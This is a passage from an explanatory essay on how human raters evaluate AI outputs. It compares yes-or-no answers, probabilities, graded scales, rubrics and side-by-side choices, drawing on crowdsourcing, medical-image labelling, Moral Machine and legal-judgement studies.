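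Very fine scales seem to cause trouble in harder tasks. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), about 600 MTurk workers judged the truthfulness of politicians' statements on a scale of 3, 6 or 101 levels. About half of the workers abandoned the task whichever scale they had, but 22% failed the quality checks with 101 levels, compared with 12% with three. The main check was to rate an obviously false statement below an obviously true one. Someone answering at random would pass it about half the time with 101 levels and only a third of the time with three, so a stricter test can't explain the higher failure rate.

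None of these studies tested the second premise, which concerns where the saved attention goes. The students in the fast-food survey seem to have used it to finish sooner, because their yes-or-no answers were no more repeatable than their graded ones. In a small follow-up, people used the same format twice, and about 89% of yeses were yeses again the second time in both formats. Raters paid per item have an even stronger reason to move on without rechecking their answers.

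The third premise has some weak support. In the truthfulness study, workers who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were also better at telling true statements from false ones. The correlation was about 0.15, which would account for about 2% of the variation between workers in that ability. This is also a comparison between more and less reflective people, so it doesn't show what happens when the same person pays closer attention. Closer attention also doesn't help raters who lack the relevant knowledge.

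If the simpler yes-or-no format frees attention, and that attention improves judgement, people giving yes-or-no answers should be more accurate than people giving probabilities. In *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues asked 200 MTurk workers to answer yes or no to whether white blood cells in images were blasts, which are cancerous, and asked another 200 for the probability. They used only images on which three pathologists had agreed, and each worker judged 100 images without feedback. With any probability above 50% counted as a yes, the average worker judged 66.3% of the images correctly in both groups.

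### Where each rater draws the line

The main objection to yes-or-no answers is that they hide doubt, as the penicillin reply showed. Three raters who put the chance of an error at 5%, 25% and 45% may all say no. The question also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough for a yes, so each rater sets their own threshold.

Dolnicar and colleagues could estimate each student's threshold for saying yes because the same students had answered both yes-or-no and on a six-point scale. They found the point on the scale that best separated each student's yeses from their noes. For 88 of the 148 students, this was the middle, as the labels implied. Another 31 were stricter, saying no to attributes that they had rated as applying a little on the six-point scale. And 25 were laxer, saying yes to attributes that they had placed on the negative side of the scale. Two raters with the same opinion of a chatbot's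 reply could therefore give opposite answers, which a developer would mistake for a real disagreement.

Graded scales don't remove this problem, because two people with the same opinion can give different scores. But a researcher can partly adjust for it afterwards, for example by comparing each score with that rater's average. A developer can also choose the threshold later. After an accident, it might decide to re-examine every output with at least a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it had collected probabilities, it could find those outputs using the old judgements, whereas with yes-or-no answers it would have to pay for new ones.

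For some purposes the lost detail hardly matters. The overall picture of the six restaurant chains was nearly the same in both formats, and a marketing manager would have drawn the same conclusions from either. Individual answers matched less well. A student's graded scores for a chain explained only 37–49% of the variation in the same student's yes-or-no scores, although some opinions may have changed in the week between. Averages are likewise enough for a developer who wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors, but not for one who has to decide about a particular reply.

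### Rare flaws and majority votes

Thresholds matter most when flaws are rare. People looking for something that seldom appears become more likely to conclude that it isn't there, so they miss more real cases and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed two older experiments in which students classified blood cells and knew in advance what share of each batch were blast cells. The students missed 51% of the blast cells when these made up only 10% of the images.

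Under the earlier rule for β*, this reluctance to say yes is sensible for a rater who only wants to be right as often as possible, but is a mistake when missing a flaw is far worse than raising a false alarm.

Developers usually hope that extra raters will make up for individual errors. Under a majority vote, that works only if the individual rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three raters independently catches a flaw with probability p, the majority catches it with probability:

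p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters each have a 40% chance of catching a flaw, independently of one another, the chance that all three catch it is 0.064 and the chance that exactly two do is 0.288. A majority of the three therefore catches it about 35% of the time, less often than a single rater would. A majority of seven catches it only 29% of the time.

The students' data show the same pattern. Majorities of seven missed more blasts than single students did when blasts made up 10% of cases, and raised more false alarms when blasts made up 90%. Voting reduced both kinds of error at 25%, 50% and 75%.

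### Probabilities from 290 crowd workers

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for prize money. Each of the 290 participants judged at least 200 images. One in three was a gold item, for which the app showed the right answer after the participant had judged it. The other images represented the unlabelled images in a real project, and participants received no feedback on them. In every group, 20% of these other images were blasts.

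The researchers varied the share of blasts among the gold items (20% or 50%) and the response format. Participants either said yes or no to whether an image showed a blast, or moved a slider to give the likelihood that it did. The researchers randomly assigned which contest each of the app's users could enter, and the four groups had between 67 and 75 members. Because the question was nearly identical in both formats, this is a cleaner test of format than most.

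The DiagnosUs app used a quadratic scoring rule to give raters a reason to state their probabilities honestly. In the simplest version, a rater who states probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the cell is a blast and 1 − p² if it isn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% scores 0.79 on average by saying 30%, but 0.75 by saying 50% and 0.70 by saying 0%. The incentive to be honest was weaker on DiagnosUs, because only the top twelve in each contest won money, and such contests can reward answers more extreme than what the rater believes.

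When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in both formats. The miss rates differed once the researchers pooled nine answers per image. For yes-or-no answers, they labelled an image a blast if at least five of the nine answers were yes, and these pooled labels missed 28% of the blasts. For probabilities, they averaged the nine answers, and the miss rate was much lower.

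Averaging raters' probabilities can produce a different verdict from a majority vote. If three raters put the probability of a flaw at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, a yes-or-no vote would be two to one for no, but the mean is 0.60, so the pooled verdict is yes. The mean takes into account that two raters were close to yes, and it gives the confident rater more influence. That extra influence is an advantage only if confident raters tend to be right. If a flaw is real and the answers are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority is correct, but the one overconfident rater lowers the mean to 0.38 and makes the pooled verdict wrong.

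In Epping and colleagues' MTurk comparison, asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers apparently improved the pooled labels for blood cell images. Individuals were equally accurate in both formats, but the pooled labels were right for 88.2% of the images with probabilities and 82.9% with yes-or-no answers. The researchers also needed fewer probability judgements than yes-or-no answers per image to reach a given accuracy.

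Another advantage of probabilities is that a researcher can correct them. If 60% of the cells to which people assign 30% turn out to be blasts, people's probabilities are too low and the researcher can raise them. This is recalibration, and Epping and colleagues used the following formula for it:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes them away from 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the gold items, whose answers they knew. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 1.1 for β, a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.56, which turns a no into a yes, while 0.05 becomes only 0.14. Recalibration can therefore catch many missed flaws without wrongly flagging every sound item.

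Recalibrating each worker separately raised individual misses to 58%, and pooling nine recalibrated workers left the rate at around 55%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each worker had judged too few gold items for a stable correction. Another reason is that when only 20% of cells are blasts, a worker of modest skill should seldom be more than 50% sure that any one of them is, so well-calibrated answers are mostly low. Averaging keeps them low, even though independent judgements that agree are stronger evidence together than any one alone. If two independent raters each put the chance at 40% against a background rate of 20%, the combined evidence implies about 64%, but the mean of their answers is still 40%.

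The researchers therefore applied the formula again, this time to the pooled probabilities. The miss rate fell to about 9%, and false alarms stayed at around 3%.

| Answers, with 20% blasts among the gold items | Blasts missed by individuals | Blasts missed after pooling nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities as stated | 35–40% | Much lower than 28% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each worker | 58% | About 55% |
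| Recalibrated for each worker and again for the crowd | Not applicable | About 9% |

The drop from 28% to 9% overstates the effect of format alone, because Epping and colleagues recalibrated only the probabilities. A developer could also recalibrate the share of yeses among nine votes, such as 44% for four yeses, or flag every image with at least three yeses. The fair test of format compares yes-or-no answers with the probabilities as stated, and the probabilities did better there too.

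Making half of the gold items blasts helped in both formats. Participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which made the two kinds of error much more evenly balanced. They seem to have judged how common blasts were largely from the feedback, since only 30% of all the images they saw were blasts. A developer who worries about rare failures could make raters more suspicious by making flaws more common among the gold items than in the real work. Because catches and false alarms rise together, the effect looks more like a shift in the criterion than a gain in sensitivity.

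Image classifiers the researchers trained on these labels showed much the same pattern of misses. A companion study, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, likewise found that training on recalibrated probabilities made models more accurate.

The raters in these experiments did not judge any AI output. They could judge a blood cell image at a glance, they answered the same question about every image, and pathologists could supply the reference answers. Chatbot replies, by contrast, vary in topic and in the kind of error they contain. A rater may be too trusting about history and too suspicious about chemistry, and no single correction would then fix both. Two of the field experiment's six authors are also affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind DiagnosUs.

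### How many points a scale needs

Graded scales fall between yes-or-no answers and probabilities, and psychologists have argued for about a century over how many points they should have. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) found that personality questionnaires were less precise with two to five options, and that going beyond six improved nothing. But the scores' relation to outside criteria did not follow this pattern.

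Personality is hard to check against the facts, so researchers at INPSY, a Czech psychology institute, used a questionnaire about height, with items such as whether people often have to stand on tiptoe to see. They then compared the scores with people's actual height. Their paper, *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), reports that the scores were more reliable with more answer options but predicted height no better. Since yes-or-no questions are quicker to answer, INPSY suggests asking more of them instead of adding options.

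That advice suits scores that add up many answers. Twenty yes-or-no questions about height can produce 21 different scores, but a single yes-or-no verdict on a chatbot's reply has only two possible values. The height study is therefore better evidence for using a set of yes-or-no checks than for using one overall pass or fail.

In crowd fact-checking, the number of levels on the rating scale made little difference to accuracy. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* averaged ten workers' answers for each statement and found similar agreement with expert fact-checkers on scales with 3, 6 and 101 levels. Agreement among the workers was very low on every scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.07 and 0.13. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) cites earlier work in which a hundred-level scale had a slight advantage.

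The crowd's averages separated true statements from false ones much more clearly after the researchers merged the experts' six categories into two. This shows that the workers could make a coarse distinction better than a fine one, but it isn't evidence for yes-or-no answers, because the workers had still answered on the original scales.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales using items that included AI output, such as chatbot replies and machine-written summaries. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Their average scores were highly reliable on all three scales and matched language models' scores best on the 0–5 scale. But the students could use fractions, so the scales differed in range and not in how fine a judgement they allowed. Agreement with a language model also doesn't show that the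 students' scores were correct, and the study had no yes-or-no condition.

### Midpoints and "don't know"

A middle option is hard to interpret. On a truthfulness scale, raters may choose it because they think a statement is half true, because they have no idea, or because they would rather not decide. On a scale with 101 levels, 23% of the fact-checkers' answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with the roughly 3% expected if they had used every level equally often.

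A question about probability removes some of this ambiguity. If a rater is certain that one sentence in a ten-sentence reply is false, the probability that the reply contains an error is 100%, however good the rest is. An answer of 50% then means that the rater can't tell. Removing the middle options, as hamel.dev recommends, makes raters who were avoiding a decision commit to one, but raters who didn't know have to guess.

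A "don't know" option lets raters who don't know answer honestly. Dolnicar and colleagues cite earlier work on brand surveys that recommends offering this option, and not telling people to guess, to get more stable answers. In those surveys, typically only about half of the people who said yes to a statement about a brand said yes again later. The figure was 89% in the fast-food survey, and the researchers attribute this partly to its well-known brands and relevant attributes. People's answers are apparently less stable when they know little about the subject.

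A developer could send every AI output that a rater marks "don't know" to a specialist. But raters who do just enough to get by also like this option. Including easy items with known answers would help to identify them.

### Forced choices about self-driving cars

How an AI should behave is often a question with no right answer, and the options people are given can create an apparent preference. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to its website saw pairs of unavoidable accidents and decided which one a self-driving car should choose. They tended to spare the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men, but they could not answer that a car should ignore age or sex.

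Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the options offered affect people's choices about whom a self-driving car should save. They randomly gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain either two options or three. With two options, 87.7% wanted the car to save women rather than men. When people could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did.

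Both figures can be true of the same people. If nearly everyone slightly prefers saving women, but would much rather the car ignored a person's sex, a forced choice will produce a large majority for saving women. The percentage reflects how many people lean each way, but not how strongly they lean or whether they would want a car to act on that preference.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team disputed the comparison in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They pointed out that the outcomes in their accident scenarios differed in several ways at once, so a visitor who thought that sex shouldn't matter could decide by the number of lives or another feature. If everyone had done so, the data would have shown no preference about sex. The preference for women was in fact weak. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, sex is the only difference between the victims,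 so people can't decide by another feature.

Awad and colleagues also objected that the third option, equal treatment, didn't mention killing, while the first two did. Bigman and Gray had already tried a version in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though it was still 92.6% on the question about sex.

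The Moral Machine had also collected answers without a forced choice. After their decisions, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for sex and physical fitness. Visitors mostly kept a clear preference for age, the number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, but not for social status, where their choices between accidents had favoured people of high status and their sliders favoured equality. The sliders started from an estimate based on each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the result, although over 99% of these visitors moved at least one.

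Equal treatment does not specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore replaced it with concrete rules, such as choosing at random, alternating between victims or staying on course. The 102 participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. Support was highest when the rule was to stay on course (76%) and lowest when it was to alternate (61%). It also depended heavily on who the victims were.

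| Third option | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a concrete impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The rows come from different samples, so wording may not explain all of the decline. For sex, a large majority rejected both of the original options under every wording of the third, so the forced choice misrepresented what people wanted. For age, the forced choice hid a division, since in the last study most answers favoured saving the young even when an impartial rule was available. Researchers who ask which of two AI actions is better can run the same check by letting some raters answer "neither" or "no difference" and trying more than one wording of that option.

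## Ratings, rubrics and side-by-side choices

Developers often show raters two replies to the same request and ask which is better, because they believe people are better at comparing replies than at scoring them. The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave this idea a mathematical form in 1927. Raters who compare replies may be right more often, agree with each other more often or finish sooner, but none of these would show that they notice flaws more easily than raters who score replies.

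### What the second reply adds

If half of all replies are flawed and a rater with sensitivity d′ judges them one at a time with a neutral threshold, the rater is right with probability Φ(d′/2). If the same rater picks the flawed reply from a pair, the probability is Φ(d′/√2), the formula given earlier for side-by-side choices. For d′ = 1, these probabilities are 69% and 76%.

A single impression is on average d′/2 from a neutral threshold, whereas the impressions of a flawed and a sound reply are on average d′ apart. Both impressions vary at random, so comparing them doubles the distance but increases the standard deviation by a factor of only √2. A rater who compares therefore does better, even though their perception is no sharper, because they have read two replies before giving one answer.

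A rater who scores both replies could in theory do as well as one who compares them. If the scale is fine enough and the rater applies it consistently, the flawed reply gets the more suspicious score in 76% of pairs. Comparing is therefore more accurate only when the scores are distorted, which can happen when raters round them, become stricter or more lenient during a session, or use the scale differently from one another. If turning an impression into a number adds as much random variation as the impression already had, the figure falls back to 69%.

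Comparing two replies can make a rater more perceptive, because a difference between them, such as the two dates in the penicillin example, can prompt the rater to check a fact. The model leaves out this effect.

### Experiments with the same items in both formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the claim with seven tasks on MTurk, none of which involved AI outputs. They randomly assigned each task's 100 participants either to enter a number for each item or to pick the item with the larger number. They then turned the numbers into choices by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

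| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
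| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In all seven tasks, people who compared items directly made fewer errors and finished sooner than people who gave each item a number. Differences in how people use the scale can't explain this, because each choice inferred from the numbers used two numbers from the same person. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two items by first giving each a number in their heads.

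The advantage was 29 percentage points for distances between cities, but only two for taglines and five for search results. The tagline and search tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's reply, since they ask for an opinion. They also have no right answers, so "error" in those rows means disagreement between participants.

A score can carry more information than a choice between two items, so the format with fewer errors per answer isn't necessarily better overall. Shah and colleagues show mathematically that choices give better estimates of quality only if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They advise researchers to try both formats on a few items with known answers before deciding.

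A more recent experiment had the same experts use both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres. The specialists scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, rested for two days, and then compared pairs of the same paintings. The researchers also converted the scores into choices about the same pairs. The experts agreed somewhat more in their actual choices than in the converted ones, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.373 compared with 0.306.

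The experts used the five-point scale very differently, even though they could consult reference paintings for each level. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. An expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s leaves many paintings tied, so they can't record which of two good paintings is better.

The design favours comparison in one respect, because every expert scored the paintings first and so already knew them when the comparisons began. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time in total, compared with 7 hours for the scores.

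### Turning choices into scores

A developer who has collected thousands of choices usually wants a score for each reply or each model. The most common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a quality, written a for item A and b for item B, and sets the probability that a rater prefers A at:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the two qualities are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is ahead by 1 and 88% if A is ahead by 2. A computer finds the qualities that best fit all the choices. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, adjusting the model until the replies raters chose get higher scores than the ones they rejected. Thurstone's older model works the same way but uses the normal curve.

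The formula uses only the difference between a and b. Two replies with qualities of 3 and 2 produce the same choices as two with qualities of −3 and −4, so no number of choices can show whether both replies are good or both are bad. A rater who picks the less dangerous of two dangerous replies gives the model the same information as one who picks the better of two excellent ones. Shah and colleagues handle this by requiring the qualities to add up to zero, but this is a convention, and a developer can't use it to judge whether the replies are fit to use.

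Ratings can supply the reference point that side-by-side choices lack. Zhao and colleagues selected a few paintings whose scores the experts had closely agreed on, and used them to fix the positions of 2, 3 and 4 on the scale. The choices then determined where the other paintings fell. Two methods of turning choices into scores gave nearly identical results with these anchors, but differed considerably more without them. A developer could do something similar by asking raters, after each choice, whether the option they chose is acceptable.

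The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality, so raters who prefer A to B and B to C should tend to prefer A to C. The experts' choices between paintings fit this assumption well. Each expert made circular choices (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in at most 4.5% of groups of three paintings.

### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that the chatbot reply with the higher score often didn't win when two replies were compared directly, which suggests that scores and choices don't always reflect the same opinion. The study used 500 pairs of short replies by Alpaca-7B, a small model. Thirteen MTurk workers scored the replies one by one from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them in pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers pooled three workers' answers in each format and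 converted the scores into choices.

| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both formats produce a tie | 13.3% |
| One format produces a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite replies | 14.2% |

The formats produced different verdicts on about 59% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its tables show that figure is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same tasks.) Only about a quarter of these disagreements were opposite preferences. In the rest, one format produced a tie.

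Workers who used the same format also disagreed often. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the ratings and the choices was 63%, since 40.6% of pairs matched exactly and another 45.0%, where only one side was "equal", earned half credit. Changing the format therefore seems to have made little more difference than changing the worker.

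The two figures aren't quite comparable, because pooled answers vary less than a single worker's. Two sets of pooled choices would probably have agreed on more than 62.7% of the pairs, so format may have had some effect. But the workers hardly agreed about these replies in either format. Both figures are low, given that random answers in the two formats would have agreed on about 56% of the pairs, based on how often each answer occurred.

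Experts who judge more substantial material agree more often, but they still often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed most about law and regulation and least about the arts. If a quarter of such experts' choices reverse when the format changes, this may only reflect the usual disagreement between two experts. Researchers need this baseline before they can attribute any disagreement to the format.

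Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format of an evaluation favours models trained with feedback in that format. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies by Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen replies against replies from an older OpenAI model. When people compared replies, training on choices raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores by 5.3. When people scored replies, training on choices raised it by 4.3 points and training on scores by 5.0.

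Each format thus favoured the model trained in that format, but the evidence is weaker for the scoring test, where a gap of 0.7 points on 553 requests could easily be chance. Only the comparison test would have given a developer a reason to prefer the model trained on choices.

### Preference reversals

Some disagreement between scores and choices may follow a pattern from gambling experiments that psychologists call preference reversal. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. One explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when setting a price and more on the odds when choosing.

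Another kind of reversal depends on whether people see one item or two. Christopher Hsee found in the 1990s that people who saw only one of two dictionaries offered more for the one with 10,000 entries and a perfect cover than for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but they can recognize a torn cover as a flaw without a comparison.

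The same is plausibly true of chatbot replies. A spelling mistake is obvious in a single reply, but an omission from a list of a drug's side effects becomes obvious only next to a fuller list. Raters might therefore penalise the spelling mistake more when they score replies one at a time and the omission more when they compare replies.

Bansal and colleagues' results can't show whether this happened, because different people did the scoring and the comparing, and the 14.2% of pairs with opposite winners could come from ordinary disagreement. The reasons some workers gave do include a suggestive example. Those who compared two replies chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the denser reply marked it down for its density. A proper test would have the same people use both formats on pairs built so that the theory predicts the winner in each format.

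### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers with pairs

To find out which format is more accurate, researchers need outputs whose correct order they already know. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create such outputs by giving Claude Opus 4.6 30 realistic tasks for lawyers, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, they asked for excellent, good and intermediate versions, with quality specified in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and nuance.

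The raters were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored all three outputs with a rubric or compared them side by side, choosing one from each of the three possible pairs. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for every task, with points for particular elements of substance, structure and style, and deductions for faults such as invented facts. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

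| | Rubric | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order, with ties counted as half | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for an individual lawyer, because they pool many judgements. There were about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels in a task. If 17 independent raters are each right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but averaging magnifies a small advantage in much the same way.

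The larger problem is that the output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have had a nearly perfect score. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker output in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The excellent output won 70.3% of these pairs before the change and 43.7% after it.

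The researchers separate the two influences with a simple model, in which L is the advantage that comes with being longer and Q is everything else that favours the excellent output:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was associated with length. If both outputs were equally long, the lawyers would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time (margin of error roughly 51% to 63%), which isn't clearly better than the 54.2% for rubrics. But length may also raise rubric scores, because a longer document has more chances to include the items in the rubric, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

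The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer documents. A longer analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten outputs may have differed from the originals in more than length. Still, the experiment can't show that comparing made the lawyers better judges of legal work. Comparing may also have been quicker partly because length is easy to see. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer replies, but the replies in their study averaged only about 50 words, while the legal documents in a pair often differed by several hundred words.

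Yang and colleagues also compared outputs of different levels on each criterion separately, and about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A criterion based on whether a memo mentions a deadline can't separate two memos that both mention it, even if only one explains what happens when the client misses it. The result is therefore evidence against these rubrics for this purpose, and a rubric that covered depth and nuance might have done better.

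### What a rubric can show

A side-by-side choice records which output the rater preferred but not why. If raters reject a legal memo because it cites a case that doesn't exist, the developer needs to know that, but the choice alone doesn't show it. A rubric would show it if its author had anticipated the problem.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) shows that an overall preference can be a poor measure of any one quality. Experts ranked AI-written research reports and also judged them on separate criteria, such as whether a report covered everything they expected. The researchers used both to check an automatic grader that scores the same criteria. The grader's coverage scores matched the experts' own judgements of coverage on 58–60% of pairs, but matched their overall preferences on only about 25%. Comparing the scores with overall preferences alone would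 have made the grader look worse at measuring coverage than it was, because those preferences also depended on other things.

The experts' overall rankings reflected different qualities. One expert's rankings followed their own judgements of relevance and coverage, while another's gave more weight to whether the sources supported the claims. Hwang and colleagues recommend overall rankings for comparing whole systems and separate judgements for assessing a particular quality. This part of the study had only five experts and 45 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

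Judging each criterion separately takes longer. The experts took 45–50 minutes to rank three reports, and about 90 minutes when they judged each criterion first. A rater's overall impression can still influence these separate judgements. Someone who likes a report may judge its individual features more favourably, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Some practitioners, for example on hamel.dev, recommend writing rubrics as yes-or-no checklists, but there is little evidence from human raters to support this. One attraction is that raters seem to agree more on yes-or-no questions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), people who coded the methods of research papers agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same for both, at 0.51 and 0.52. This implies chance agreement of about 61% for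 the yes-or-no questions and 35% for the multiple-choice ones. The questions also differed in content, so this wasn't a test of format alone.

Sensible checklist questions can fail to predict what people prefer. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) manually reviewed 102 checklist items that aligned poorly with human evaluations and considered over 85% of them usable. If raters like a well-written reply with a wrong date, the question "Are all the dates correct?" will match their preferences poorly, but a developer who cares about accuracy still has good reason to keep it.

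### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing two outputs is usually quicker than scoring one carefully, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs. With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight outputs and 1,225 for fifty.

At the lawyers' median times, comparing every pair of three outputs would take about 6 minutes, and scoring all three with a rubric would take about 14. The two methods would take about the same time for six outputs, and the rubric would be quicker for more than six. For eight outputs, scoring with the rubric would take 38 minutes and comparing every pair would take 54.

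In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues observed this with real participants. Twenty people judged eight texts by four language models on qualities such as correctness and readability, with five assigned to each method.

| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 for each text | 26 minutes |
| Yes, no or "I don't know" for each criterion | 33 minutes |
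| Best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes |
| Side-by-side choice for all 28 pairs | 61 minutes |

Participants took about 2.2 minutes to choose between two texts side by side and 3.3 minutes to score one text, but the choices took more than twice as long in total because there were 28 pairs. Three of the five called the work tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim because the same texts kept coming back. Comparing every pair can encourage careless reading, which makes judgements worse.

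The group with yes-or-no criteria used a small version of a binary checklist. This group took longer than the one with 1–5 scores, the opposite of the fast-food survey's result, and two of its five members wanted options such as "partly true". With only five people in each group, the difference in time may well be due to chance. GPT-4 ranked first under all four methods, but the order of the other three models varied, which could also be due to the small groups.

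Developers rarely need to have every pair compared. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre. The researchers chose this number after a trial in which a language model judged every pair, and half of the pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set. Chains of comparisons must still link all the items, because the Bradley–Terry model can't place two groups on one scale if nobody has compared any member of one with any member of the other.

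### Ties and slight preferences

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters often disagree when two outputs are close in quality. If the qualities differ by 0.1, each rater prefers the better output about 52% of the time, and two independent raters make the same choice about half the time. If the qualities differ by 2, they agree about 79% of the time. Low agreement may therefore mean that the outputs are similar rather than that the raters are careless or the format is bad. Hwang and colleagues found that their experts agreed more when the comparison included only three systems of clearly different quality.

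Many comparison tasks offer a tie for such cases, but raters differ in how readily they use it. Zhao and colleagues apply an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that includes this tendency:

P(tie) = ν√(AB) / (A + B + ν√(AB))

Here A and B stand for eᵃ and eᵇ, and ν is the rater's readiness to call a tie. If two outputs are equally good, a rater with a ν of 0.2 calls a tie 9% of the time, and one with a ν of 1 calls it 33% of the time. Like the threshold for objecting to a single reply, ν can differ between two people who see the same things. Among the painting experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

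Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, found that most disagreements between people judging chatbot answers involved a tie. Their raters judged 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The researchers excluded one rater who agreed less with the rest, and the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two raters, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because pairs on which both raters pick a winner tend to be easier to judge.

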